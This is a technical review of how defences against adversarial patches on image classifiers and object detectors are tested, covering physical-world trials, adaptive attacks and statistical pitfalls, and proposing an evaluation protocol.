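Modern certified methods lose little clean accuracy, but they need many more model runs. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per picture on one graphics card. With fewer masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. HiCert took 160 milliseconds with 36 masks, and could take as little as 20 milliseconds with fewer, larger masks. MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, or about 2.4 seconds each. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a video system could run PatchCleanser on only some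 of the frames, or spread the masked pictures over several graphics cards. The guarantee wouldn't cover any skipped frames.

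## Testing detectors at different angles, distances and light levels

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet against one printed patch. They filmed a banana on its own and next to Brown's patch, in various positions and orientations. Without SentiNet, VGG-16 classified all 610 clean frames correctly and all 541 patched frames incorrectly. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the patched frames and passed 90.2% of the clean ones.

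The resulting false alarm rate of 9.8% is about twice the 4.8% measured for the same network on image files. This test reused the settings from the digital test, including its random ImageNet pictures, which may not have suited this footage. The paper also describes the inert pattern inconsistently, as a checkerboard in the text and as random noise in the results table.

A majority vote over every ten frames would have classified the whole clean video correctly and rejected the whole attacked one, but that is only about 115 votes, all on one banana and one patch. Chou and colleagues did not report the light level, the distance or the range of angles. The patch also fooled the network in every frame, so the camera never reached a position where the attack began to fail. The test is good evidence that SentiNet can catch a printed patch, but it doesn't show how performance changes with viewpoint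 or light.

### A benchmark of eleven defences

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tests 11 defences, not including SentiNet, against 13 attack methods on 11 object detectors. Two of the defences are certified, and the other nine find or weaken patches without a guarantee. The team made 94 patches and pasted each into 1,000 pictures, giving 94,000 images.

The table shows the average precision (AP) for detecting people under hiding attacks, after each uncertified defence has processed the images. The last column gives each defence's lowest AP across all combinations of attack and object detector.

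| Defence | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | Not listed |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Z-Mask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The top three averages are too close to identify a best method. NAPGuard came first on five of the object detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. NutNet had the best worst-case result, and it took 71 milliseconds per picture, while PAD took about 30 seconds. But on YOLOv7, where the attacks were weakest, NutNet lowered AP from 65.14 without a defence to 63.66, doing slightly more harm than the attacks it removed.

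The team also measured how accurately each defence located the patch. They divided the number of pixels shared by the defence's mask and the real patch by the total number of pixels covered by at least one of them. For a patch of 1,000 pixels, a mask that covers 600 of them and nothing else scores 0.6. A mask that covers the whole patch and 4,000 pixels of background scores only 0.2, even though it removes the attack completely and the object detector may still recognize the person from what is left.

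In the benchmark, NAPGuard located one naturalistic patch better than PAD did, scoring 35.0 out of 100 against 18.6, but AP for people was higher with PAD (84.6) than with NAPGuard (74.0). The team concludes that researchers should judge defences by whether the object detector finds the person. That is right for a system that repairs pictures, but a system that raises an alarm should be judged by its detection rate and false alarm rate. The benchmark's four measures include neither, so its results can't be compared directly with SentiNet's.

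The two certified methods were DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, which runs the object detector on many partly masked copies of the picture. Against one patch on YOLOv3, they reached an AP of 68.50 and 69.16, compared with 87.42 for NutNet and 32.20 for no defence. With two patches, both lost less than half a point, while NutNet lost about three. A test with one known attack can't measure the main benefit of certification, which is protection against attacks nobody has tried.

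### Thirty printed patches and 540 frames

For the physical test, the team printed 30 patches and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. They used five light levels, numbered from 1 (darkest) to 5 (brightest), with no measurements in lux, the standard unit for light falling on a surface.

The defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera. Between −30 and 30 degrees, AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The defences did better in brighter light, where the attacks were also weaker. AP rose from 60 to 85 with distance, and the team attributes this to the attack losing strength. (The text gives the starting distance as 0 metres, although the nearest test position was 3 metres.)

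PAD was near the top in the digital test, but many other defences did better in the physical one because PAD often removed people along with the patches, as its masks showed. PAD looks for areas that differ from their surroundings, which can include a person standing in front of a plain background. Apart from PAD, methods that did well on image files generally did well on the photographs.

These results come from only 540 frames covering 30 patches, an average of 18 frames per patch. Three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations, so each patch has an average of 1.2 frames per combination, even before the frames are divided by angle. Splitting the angles into six 30-degree ranges gives 90 combinations with an average of six frames each, so a typical combination can include at most six of the 30 patches.

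The averages for a single condition are more reliable, with about 180 frames per distance and 108 per light level if the team divided the frames evenly. They can show a general trend, but not how a defence performs under a combination of conditions, such as dim light at 9 metres.

### When the attack weakens by itself

A defence can seem to improve at a difficult angle only because the patch stops working there. The invented numbers below illustrate this for 100 photographs of a person at each angle.

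| Angle | Hidden without the defence | Hidden with the defence | Found with the defence | Successful attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 80 | 24 | 76% | 70% |
| 30° | 50 | 20 | 80% | 60% |
| 60° | 10 | 8 | 92% | 20% |

Judged by how often the object detector finds the person, the defence does best at 60 degrees. But at that angle it stops only 2 of the 10 attacks that work, compared with 56 of 80 when the patch faces the camera. The last column is

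$$1-\frac{\text{hidden with the defence}}{\text{hidden without it}}$$

This assumes that the defence never hides a person who was visible before. PAD's mistakes show that it can, so an evaluator should compare results photograph by photograph.

The same effect could explain many of the benchmark's physical-world results. A defence that did nothing would also score better at 9 metres than at 3, and better in bright light than in dim light. A patch is usually strongest when it faces the camera, so the low scores at nearly head-on angles don't show that the defences themselves work worse there.

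Without a defense, an attack's success rate can vary greatly between positions. For *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including three traffic signs, and photographed each object about 305 times. They computed the patches using the same vision transformer they tested. The table shows how often the transformer gave the label the attacker chose.

| Distance | Under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
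|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | Not listed |

At distances under a metre and angles above 45 degrees, almost any defence would look perfect. The 66.89% in the next row is surprising, and may be due more to which objects the camera saw from those positions than to any benefit of tilting the patch.

A digital test would have missed the collapse at close range. Yuan and Zhang warped the patch to fit each view and pasted it into a picture of the scene, which gave a predicted success rate of 59.85% for that position. Averaging over all positions would have hidden the error, because the digital test's overall prediction of 51.72% was fairly close to the real 45.26%. Their own method, which builds a 3D model of the scene from photographs and attaches the patch to a surface in it, predicted 0.00% for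 the same close-range position. It was less accurate beyond 3 metres, where it predicted 42.17% for patches facing the camera and the real figure was 24.70%.

Difficult positions cause mistakes even without a patch, so for attacks that only need a wrong label or a missing object, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate on clean views.

### A printed patch indoors, in sunlight and in shade

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, report how often the attack succeeds without a defence in each condition of their physical test. Their defence redraws the whole picture with a diffusion model in two passes, each replacing alternate squares of a checkerboard. It then sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed from the original, and keeps the redrawn version of the group that changed more. Because it always makes two groups, DisPatch replaces part of every picture, even a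 clean one. It can repair an attacked picture, but would need a further test to flag an attack.

The researchers attached a 12-inch (30-centimetre) patch to a person and selected 600 frames from several videos. The table shows how often the person remained hidden.

| Object detector | Condition | No defence | NutNet | PAD | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Indoors | 99% | 24% | 39% | 20% |
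| YOLOv3 | Outdoors, lit | 80% | 23% | 40% | 17% |
| YOLOv3 | Outdoors, shade | 100% | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 42% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors, lit | 43% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors, shade | 36% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

On YOLOv3, NutNet stopped 71% of the successful attacks in the light and 73% in the shade, by the formula above. Fewer attacks still worked in the light (23%, compared with 27% in the shade) because the patch was weaker there even without a defence. PAD stopped 50% in the light and 79% in the shade, a much bigger difference than the results for the other two defences would suggest.

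If the frames were evenly divided, each row covers only about 100 of them, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Ma and colleagues used a strict threshold, counting the person as hidden whenever the object detector was less than 90% confident. Their results don't include a miss rate for the same person without the patch, so some misses may have had other causes.

They also ran the defences on 873 APRICOT photographs, which contain appearing attacks. Without a defence, the patch made the object detector report a false object in 42.4% of the photographs. This fell to 33.8% with PAD, 25.0% with NutNet and 24.8% with DisPatch. SAC lowered the rate only to 41.1% on average, and on one object detector, SSD, it raised the rate from 31.5% to 43.7%.

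A defence may fail partly because of how it covers the patch. Ma and colleagues show examples in which PAD found the patch and painted it black, and the object detector then reported the black shape as an object. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, however, found that black worked better than grey against digital hiding attacks. A defender who expects both kinds of attack should test the fill colour on both.

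### What the APRICOT photographs can test

For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) asked 20 volunteers to photograph printed patches in public places with their phones. The photographs show varied scenes but few extreme angles. People who later judged the angles by eye put 39.1% of the photographs within 5 degrees of head-on, 59.5% between 5 and 45 degrees, and only 1.5% (15 photographs) beyond 45 degrees.

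Nine of the 15 steep-angle photographs contain patches computed for Faster R-CNN. The patch made that model report a false object in seven of the nine (78%), compared with 42% of the head-on photographs. The true rate at steep angles could be anywhere from about 45% to 94%, so these data can't show whether steep angles help the attacker.

Differences in patch size complicate the comparison with digital tests. Patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the attacker's chosen object in 50% of digital images but only 17% of photographs. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while most printed ones covered only about 2%. Among patches covering less than 10%, the chosen object appeared more often in photographs (15%) than in digital images (7%), but false objects of any kind appeared less often (41% compared with 80%). Printing and photography therefore account for only part of the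 gap.

Braunegg and colleagues also trained a Faster R-CNN to find patches, using images with patches pasted in. When it was also trained to detect ordinary objects, its AP on the photographs was 94.3. A control version trained with patches of random noise instead of adversarial ones reached 93.6. Both probably learned to detect colourful, textured shapes, and most of the confident false alarms were on such objects. Tests of patch detectors should therefore include harmless bold prints, because plain clean scenes would make a detector like this look better than it is.

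### Adding camera noise

Cameras produce noisier pictures in dim light, and noise can affect both the attack and the detector. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, applied ten patches to pictures from ImageNet and COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. They then added one of three kinds of noise to the test pictures. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount, shot noise imitates random variation in the number of photons reaching the sensor, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values.

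The table shows the attack success rate for some of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Patch only | Patch and Gaussian noise | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 46.11% | 78.31% | 77.20% |
| VGG-16 | 11.74% | 39.43% | 38.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.04% | 27.72% | 30.34% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.71% | 4.14% | 5.70% |

ResNet-50's accuracy also fell, from 82.70% on clean pictures to 60.85% with a patch and 19.65% with a patch and Gaussian noise. But the accuracy results don't include noise without a patch, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from noise alone. The success rates are better evidence because they seem to count only the attacker's chosen label, which noise alone would rarely produce. ResNet-50's error rate was far higher than the attack's 7.04% success rate, which suggests that other wrong labels weren't counted.

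Kumar and Agarwal also trained simple classifiers to recognize patched pictures, using features from VGG-16 or a vision transformer. When the test used the same patch as the training, the best combination of classifier and features was about 99% accurate. When it used other patches, the best combination averaged 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, and noise lowered these averages by another 5 to 6 points. Unfamiliar patches therefore reduced accuracy more than noise did. Kumar and Agarwal report only overall accuracy, so it's unclear whether the noise caused missed attacks or false alarms.

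Kumar and Agarwal's finding that attacks are stronger in noisy pictures is consistent with the benchmark's finding that printed patches work better in dim light. But they did not test printed attacks, and a real camera removes some noise before the picture reaches the model. Finding out how much of the effect remains requires photographs taken in measured light.

### A test protocol

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by following the same procedure in each scene:

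1. Set every threshold beforehand, on scenes that are not part of the test.
2. Choose distances, angles and light levels from the camera's real use, and include some positions where the attack starts to fail. Three of each give 27 combinations.
3. At each combination, photograph the scene without a patch, with an ordinary bold print of the same size, and with the adversarial patch. Keep everything else the same. Bagley and colleagues used cardboard figures partly because real people change their pose between shots.
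4. Measure the light at the patch in lux, and record the camera's exposure settings. Suitable levels might be 10 lux for a lit street, 500 for an office and 10,000 for daylight. The brightness of the picture is no substitute, because most cameras adjust their exposure automatically.
5. Run the protected model alone on all the photographs. Report the attack success rate for each combination, along with the error rates for the clean scene and the ordinary print.
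6. Run the patch detector. Report its detection rate separately for attacks that worked and attacks that failed, and its false alarm rate separately for clean scenes and ordinary prints.

The evaluator then repeats this in new scenes, changing the place, the patch and the person or object. Extra frames of the same scene add much less information. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) used printed patches filmed from the air at 25 frames a second, so ten seconds of video gives 250 frames of nearly the same view. The attack's strength, measured by a ratio of the object detector's score where lower means a stronger attack, depended heavily on the vehicle and the light. In one car park, the ratio fell to 0.208 in one case and only 0.746 in another.

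A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a set of frames is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number per scene, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same scene, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If $\rho$ is 0.5, then 1,000 frames are equivalent to about 39 independent observations when they come from 20 scenes, and about 182 when they come from 100 scenes.

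Each rate also needs a confidence interval. For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ independent scenes, the 95% Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\qquad z=1.96$$

If a detector catches 18 of 20 attacks, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 70% to 97%. If it catches 90 of 100, the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%.

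Small tests can look more convincing than they are. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a training method meant to make sign classifiers more robust. The researchers stuck printed bars on a real speed limit sign, photographed it from four distances, and ran four classifiers on each photograph. The ordinary classifiers were right in 6 of 16 cases and those trained with the method in 12 of 16. Even if all 16 cases were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, at 18% to 61% and 51% to 90%. But the cases came from only four photographs of one sign, so the uncertainty is larger than those intervals suggest.

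A test that photographs 20 scenes three times at each of 27 combinations of angle, distance and light level needs 1,620 photographs. That may still be too few for combinations where the patch often fails. If only 10 of the 20 attacks work at one combination and the detector catches nine of them, the confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 60% to 98%. The evaluator should add scenes at that combination before comparing it with another.

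## Testing detectors against an attacker who knows them

In the video tests of ASD, adversarial training alone almost completely defeated real adversarial clothing, but its designers had targeted an undefended object detector. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested clothes designed with knowledge of the defence. They printed one shirt-and-trousers set designed against an ordinary Faster R-CNN and another designed against an adversarially trained one. The first set hid its wearer from the adversarially trained detector in 5.47% of video frames, and the second in 76.56%.

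An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. An attacker who has read a detector's paper can search for a pattern that the detector misses, and a high detection rate on older patterns is weak evidence that the search will fail.

Zhang and colleagues made four sets of clothes. The third targets FNC, a defence that caps unusually strong activity inside the network, and the fourth targets the ordinary detector, the adversarially trained one and FNC together. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera. The table shows how often the object detector missed the wearer under six of the nine defences.

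| Defence in use | Clothes designed against no defence | Against adversarial training | Against FNC | Against all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
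| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

The percentages fit a total of 128 frames, and there is no miss rate for ordinary clothes, so only large differences mean much. LGS did well against two of the sets and badly against the other two, although nobody had designed any of them against LGS. SAC and NAPGuard failed without the attacker having to adapt to them. Their figures are exactly the same as those for no defence, probably because they never recognized the clothing as a patch.

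Changing the patch size can have a similar effect. In a digital test with flat patches of the usual size, FNC kept AP above 53 even against patches designed to defeat it, compared with 37.30 for the undefended detector. When those patches were 1.5 times as wide, FNC no longer helped. A test with older patches would not have revealed this, because AP against them stayed above 60 at every size.

### Ten detectors in 2017

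Researchers had learned the same lesson earlier with digital perturbations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but not its parameters or exact training data.

The second attacker defeated all ten detectors. Six of them were also much less effective against the first attacker than their designers believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. The table shows three examples. MNIST is a set of small pictures of handwritten digits.

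| Detector | Pictures | Simple attacks caught | Stronger attack caught, attacker unaware of the detector | Success of an attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "attack" label | MNIST | Nearly 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Second network that reads the first one's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | Complete, no rate given |
| Dropout, which switches off random neurons and checks whether predictions vary | MNIST | 96% | 75% | 98% |

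The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a successful defence. That attack had relied on a score that was a poor guide for the optimization. When they changed what the attack optimized, it succeeded 98% of the time.

Keeping the parameters secret didn't help much either. Attacks computed on a substitute model trained on different pictures evaded the detector that adds an extra label 98% of the time.

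Another detector worked on MNIST only because the border pixels are almost always zero and the attacks changed them. On colour photographs, it could not distinguish attacked pictures from unaltered ones. A patch detector could depend on a similar quirk of the test data, such as the unnaturally clean edges of a patch pasted in by software.

These results are a reason to discount a high detection rate until someone has seriously tried to evade the detector. They don't show that SentiNet or any other patch detector fails, because all ten detectors looked for small digital perturbations in images 28 or 32 pixels wide.

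### What Chou and colleagues tested

Chou and colleagues considered an attacker who knows everything about SentiNet, but they examined its components one at a time. Their introduction mentions seven attacks, but the text describes only six and gives a measured success rate for only one of them.

| Component | What the attacker tries to do | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Produce a chosen heatmap by altering the whole picture | An example | Works, but needs control of every pixel |
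| Heatmap | Move the heat away from the patch | An example | Failed; the heat stayed near the patch |
| Heatmap | Fool the model and keep the patch out of the heatmap | Measured on 4,000 pictures per setting | Did both about 10% of the time |
| Class proposals | Make SentiNet subtract part of the patch | Argument | Very hard, perhaps impossible |
| Class proposals | Make the picture split into useless segments | Argument, from inspecting the algorithm | Unlikely to work |
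| Final decision | Tamper with the model's response to the inert pattern | Argument, and similar results with two patterns | The defender can choose the pattern afterwards |

Chou and colleagues optimized patches both to fool the model and to stay out of the Grad-CAM heatmap, and at the best compromise about 10% of attempts did both. They varied the weight on each goal, made 40 patches at each weighting, and applied each patch to 100 ImageNet pictures. A patch counted as hidden if its overlap with the highlighted region was below 0.5. More weight on hiding made the patches worse at fooling the model. Chou and colleagues conclude that an attacker gains little by attacking the heatmap.

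That is evidence of a conflict between the two goals, but 10% isn't small. In SentiNet's ordinary test, only 5 of the 400 pictures with one toaster patch (1.25%) both fooled the model and escaped detection. If every hidden patch also escaped detection, the adaptive attack would succeed eight times as often. The 10% is also an average over 40 patches, and an attacker would print the most effective one.

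SentiNet may still catch a hidden patch, however. If the mask contains 45% of a patch, that piece might be enough to change the labels of other pictures. Chou and colleagues didn't report running these patches through the pasting test, so the share that would escape SentiNet as a whole is unknown.

### The parts defended by argument

SentiNet subtracts the heatmaps of other labels to separate the patch from ordinary objects. An attacker could try to build a patch in which one area suggests a second label, so that SentiNet subtracts that area and tests only what is left. This works only if the remaining piece is too weak to change a label on its own. Chou and colleagues expect such a patch to be very hard to make and invite other researchers to try.

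Jujutsu's retest of SentiNet gives some reason to doubt this part of the defence. It attributed many of SentiNet's misses to the subtraction, although the patches it used were not designed to exploit that step. However, SentiNet also tests the original mask, so an attacker would have to make that mask ineffective too.

The argument about segmentation is stronger. An attacker who controls only a small area has little influence on how selective search divides the rest of the picture, which is partly why Chou and colleagues chose this method. A neural network could segment the picture in about 0.02 seconds instead of 2, but an attacker can manipulate the position and size of the segments it produces.

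For the final decision, the SentiNet paper considers an attacker who supplied the model and trained it to recognize the inert pattern as the target label. It isn't clear that this would help the attacker, because it would keep the model's confidence high, and SentiNet treats high confidence under the inert pattern as a sign of attack. A model that lost confidence whenever it saw the pattern would be a bigger problem, since a small patch would then get the same scores as a large harmless object. The paper's remedy, which covers both cases, is for the defender to choose the pattern after receiving the model and check how the model responds to it.

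With an untampered model, the attacker has to get past the final decision using the patch alone. Chou and colleagues measured one patch that does this, the partly transparent one covering more than 35% of the picture. They did not test an attack that optimized a small patch against the mask, the pasting test and the boundary together, so SentiNet has no overall detection rate for adaptive attacks.

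### Patches that stay out of the heatmap

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, hid patches from Grad-CAM much more successfully. They wanted to test whether Grad-CAM reliably shows the cause of a prediction. If an attacker can change only the pixels inside a patch, the cause of the new label must be inside it, and a reliable heatmap should highlight the patch.

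Their patches were 64 by 64 pixels, or 8.2% of the picture, and sat in a fixed corner, the top left in most tests and the top right for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. They measured the share of the heatmap's total value inside the patch. An even heatmap would have 8.2% there. In the table, GAIN is a network trained with extra supervision to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate.

| Network | Patch | Produced the target label | Share of heat in the patch area |
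|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.26% |
| VGG-19 | Hidden | 77.88% | 6.80% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | Hidden | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Hidden | 93.6% | 5.3% |
| GAIN | Ordinary | 94.34% | 37.90% |
| GAIN | Hidden | 94.70% | 3.2% |

The VGG-19 figures come from 50,000 ImageNet images. Hiding the patch lowered the attack's success rate by about 22 percentage points on VGG-19, by less than 10 on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, and not at all on GAIN.

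Subramanya and colleagues also made universal hidden patches, one for each of the 20 object classes in the Pascal VOC pictures, and tested them on new pictures with GAIN. Seventeen produced the target label more than 90% of the time, and the other three were "table" (87.3%), "boat" (84.5%) and "cow" (34.3%). None of the 20 had more than 3.7% of the heat in its area. Grad-CAM also put little heat on some universal patches that were not designed to be hidden. The "bus" patch of this kind had 0.0% of the heat and produced its target label 92.6% of the time.

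A second saliency method, which slides a small black square over the picture and measures how far the label's score falls, found more than Grad-CAM did. On GAIN, it put 31.59% of the heat on the hidden patches, compared with 80.44% for ordinary ones. A defender could therefore compare the two methods. However, these patches had been optimized only against Grad-CAM, and an attacker could try to evade both.

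### Why the two results differ

Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap, the most obvious being the patch's position. A patch made for one fixed corner, away from the main object, has to evade the detector only there. Chou and colleagues used Brown's method, so their patches had to work at many positions. That is closer to a physical attack, in which the attacker can't choose where the patch will appear in every frame.

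The patches behind the 77.88% were also computed for individual pictures, which is easier. SentiNet's pasting test would probably miss many of those patches even with a perfect heatmap. The universal patches are a better comparison, but Subramanya and colleagues tested them on a network with 20 classes, while an ImageNet classifier has 1,000. Chou and colleagues ran their heatmap attacks on another network, VGG-16.

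The two teams also defined "hidden" differently. Chou and colleagues counted pictures in which a patch met both goals. Subramanya and colleagues reported a separate average for each goal, which doesn't directly show how often both were met in the same picture but does allow a lower limit. On average, 6.80% of a picture's heat was inside the patch, so at most 13.6% of the pictures can have had half or more of their heat there, since a larger share would push the average above 6.80%. The patch produced the target label in 77.88% of the pictures, so in at least 64% it did so with less than half of the heat on it. The definitions are therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference between 10% and 77.88%.

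A low share of heat doesn't show what SentiNet's mask would contain, because SentiNet keeps every cell with at least 15% of the highest value. On a grid of 14 by 14 cells, the corner patch covers 16 of the 196. If those 16 share 6.8% of the heat equally, each has 0.425%. The mask then depends on where the other 93.2% falls:

| Where the rest of the heat falls | Heat in each of those cells | Patch cell as a share of the maximum | SentiNet's mask |
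|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the other 180 cells | 0.52% | 82% | Covers the whole picture, including the patch |
| On 20 cells over an object | 4.66% | 9% | Covers the object and leaves out the patch |

SentiNet could miss the attack in both cases. In the first case, it would paste the whole picture unless the subtraction removed most of the background, and the whole picture behaves like a large harmless object. In the second, it would paste the wrong object.

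Finally, the 10% is what one optimization achieved, and a better one might do more, as with the dropout detector. The later results show that a patch can change the label without standing out in Grad-CAM, at least in a fixed corner, so the conflict that Chou and colleagues measured does not hold for all patches.

Neither team printed its hidden patches. A printed patch would have to work despite changes in colour, angle and distance while also staying out of the heatmap, and it might do only some of this. Neither team ran the corner patches through the whole of SentiNet, either. Testing the universal patches at random positions would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.

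### Secure, or hard to test?

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tests the uncertified defences against adaptive attacks. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD lost little of its performance. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, but that defences hold up relatively well if they use complex or random models or look for a property every patch needs.

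However, the attacks weren't equally direct. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the team repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers for SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, so the people who designed those defences also designed the attacks on them. For NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO, the team optimized patches directly against the defence's output. They couldn't do this with PAD because it relies on Segment Anything, and they couldn't trace gradients through that model. Instead, they made the patches resemble their surroundings, which weakens the differences PAD uses to detect patches.

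PAD's good result may therefore mean that it is secure, or only that this indirect attack was weak. The same doubt applies to DIFFender, which the team found less vulnerable than NutNet because its diffusion model's randomness makes an attack harder to train. A missing or noisy gradient makes a successful patch harder to find, but such a patch may still exist. The dropout detector was also random, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it by optimizing the attack over several random versions of the network.

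The team argues that a patch without the high entropy that Jedi detects, or the excessive activity that Z-Mask detects, is also a weaker attack. If true, this would be a better reason for confidence in these defenses, but it resembles SentiNet's argument about saliency and needs the same kind of test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, clothes that were not designed to evade Jedi still hid their wearers from a Jedi-protected detector in 78.91% of frames, so any protection the entropy requirement gives against small patches did not carry over to whole garments.

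### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, for many digital attacks, the gap in difficulty between detecting an attack and recovering the right label is smaller than it seems. Tramèr also co-wrote the SentiNet paper.

Take a detector that either gives a label or rejects the input. Suppose that it labels a clean picture $x$ correctly and that, for every altered version within a distance $\epsilon$, it either gives the right label or rejects it. This detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is right for every altered version within $\epsilon/2$:

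1. Given an altered picture $\hat x$, run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label. It must be right, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search all the pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that picture, $x'$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within range.

The label of $x'$ is also right, since $x'$ can't be too far from the clean picture:

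$$d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

The search would take far too long in practice. But the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr points to evidence that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A claim of very robust detection therefore deserves as much scepticism as the same claim about classification.

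Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's CIFAR-10 results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks where the best existing one reached 30%. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of these detectors. The check still works with newer figures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model described earlier keeps 75.28% accuracy at 8/255, so a detector with a reported 90% at 16/255 would imply a major advance in classification.

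The theorem doesn't apply directly to patches. The last step of the proof uses the triangle inequality, which limits the size of two combined changes to the sum of their sizes, and patch size doesn't satisfy it. Suppose $\hat x$ has a 16-pixel patch in one corner, and $x'$ adds another in the opposite corner. Each step changes a 16-pixel square, but the smallest square that contains both changes is the whole picture. Tramèr names SentiNet among the defences for which someone would first have to define a suitable distance.

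One option is to define the distance between two pictures as the smallest number of fixed-size patches needed to cover every pixel that differs. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the same proof shows that a detector that handles any two patches can be turned into a slow classifier that recovers the right label despite any one patch. Certified methods follow a similar pattern, using one mask to raise an alarm and two to recover the right label.

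Even this version of the theorem has little bearing on SentiNet, because it concerns detectors that handle every possible patch of a given size, and SentiNet is meant to detect only universal patches. SentiNet's 99.7% detection rate with two toaster patches was measured on one known pattern, so it doesn't imply a robust classifier. The theorem is a useful check on any claim that a detector catches every patch up to a given size.

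### What a credible adaptive test contains

The test should attack the model and the detector together, and count the photographs in which the model is wrong and no alarm goes off. Looking at either rate alone can be misleading, as these invented figures for 100 photographs show:

| Patch | Fooled the model | Of those, flagged | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 40 | 10 | 30 |

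The adaptive patch fools the model less than half as often, but it gets through six times as often.

The evaluator should fix the detector's thresholds before the attack begins and report the false alarm rate they produce. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. They also recommend testing on more than one image dataset and publishing the code. Seven of the ten detectors they attacked came without code, so they had to rebuild those seven first.

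One failed attack doesn't show that a detector is robust. If a component is random or gives no usable gradient, the evaluator should also try attacks that average over the randomness, replace the component with a similar one that has a gradient, or need no gradient. Attacks designed against other defences are also worth including because they sometimes work better than expected. Someone other than the detector's designers should run at least some of these attacks. The evaluator can check the attack itself by enlarging the patch step by step. If the attack still fails when the patch covers most of the picture, the attack is probably faulty, because a patch that large should be able to determine the label by itself.

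Testers should report the smallest patch that evades the detector and how often it does so, rather than results for a single patch size. They should also state what the attacker knew and give separate results for an attacker who lacks the detector's parameters.

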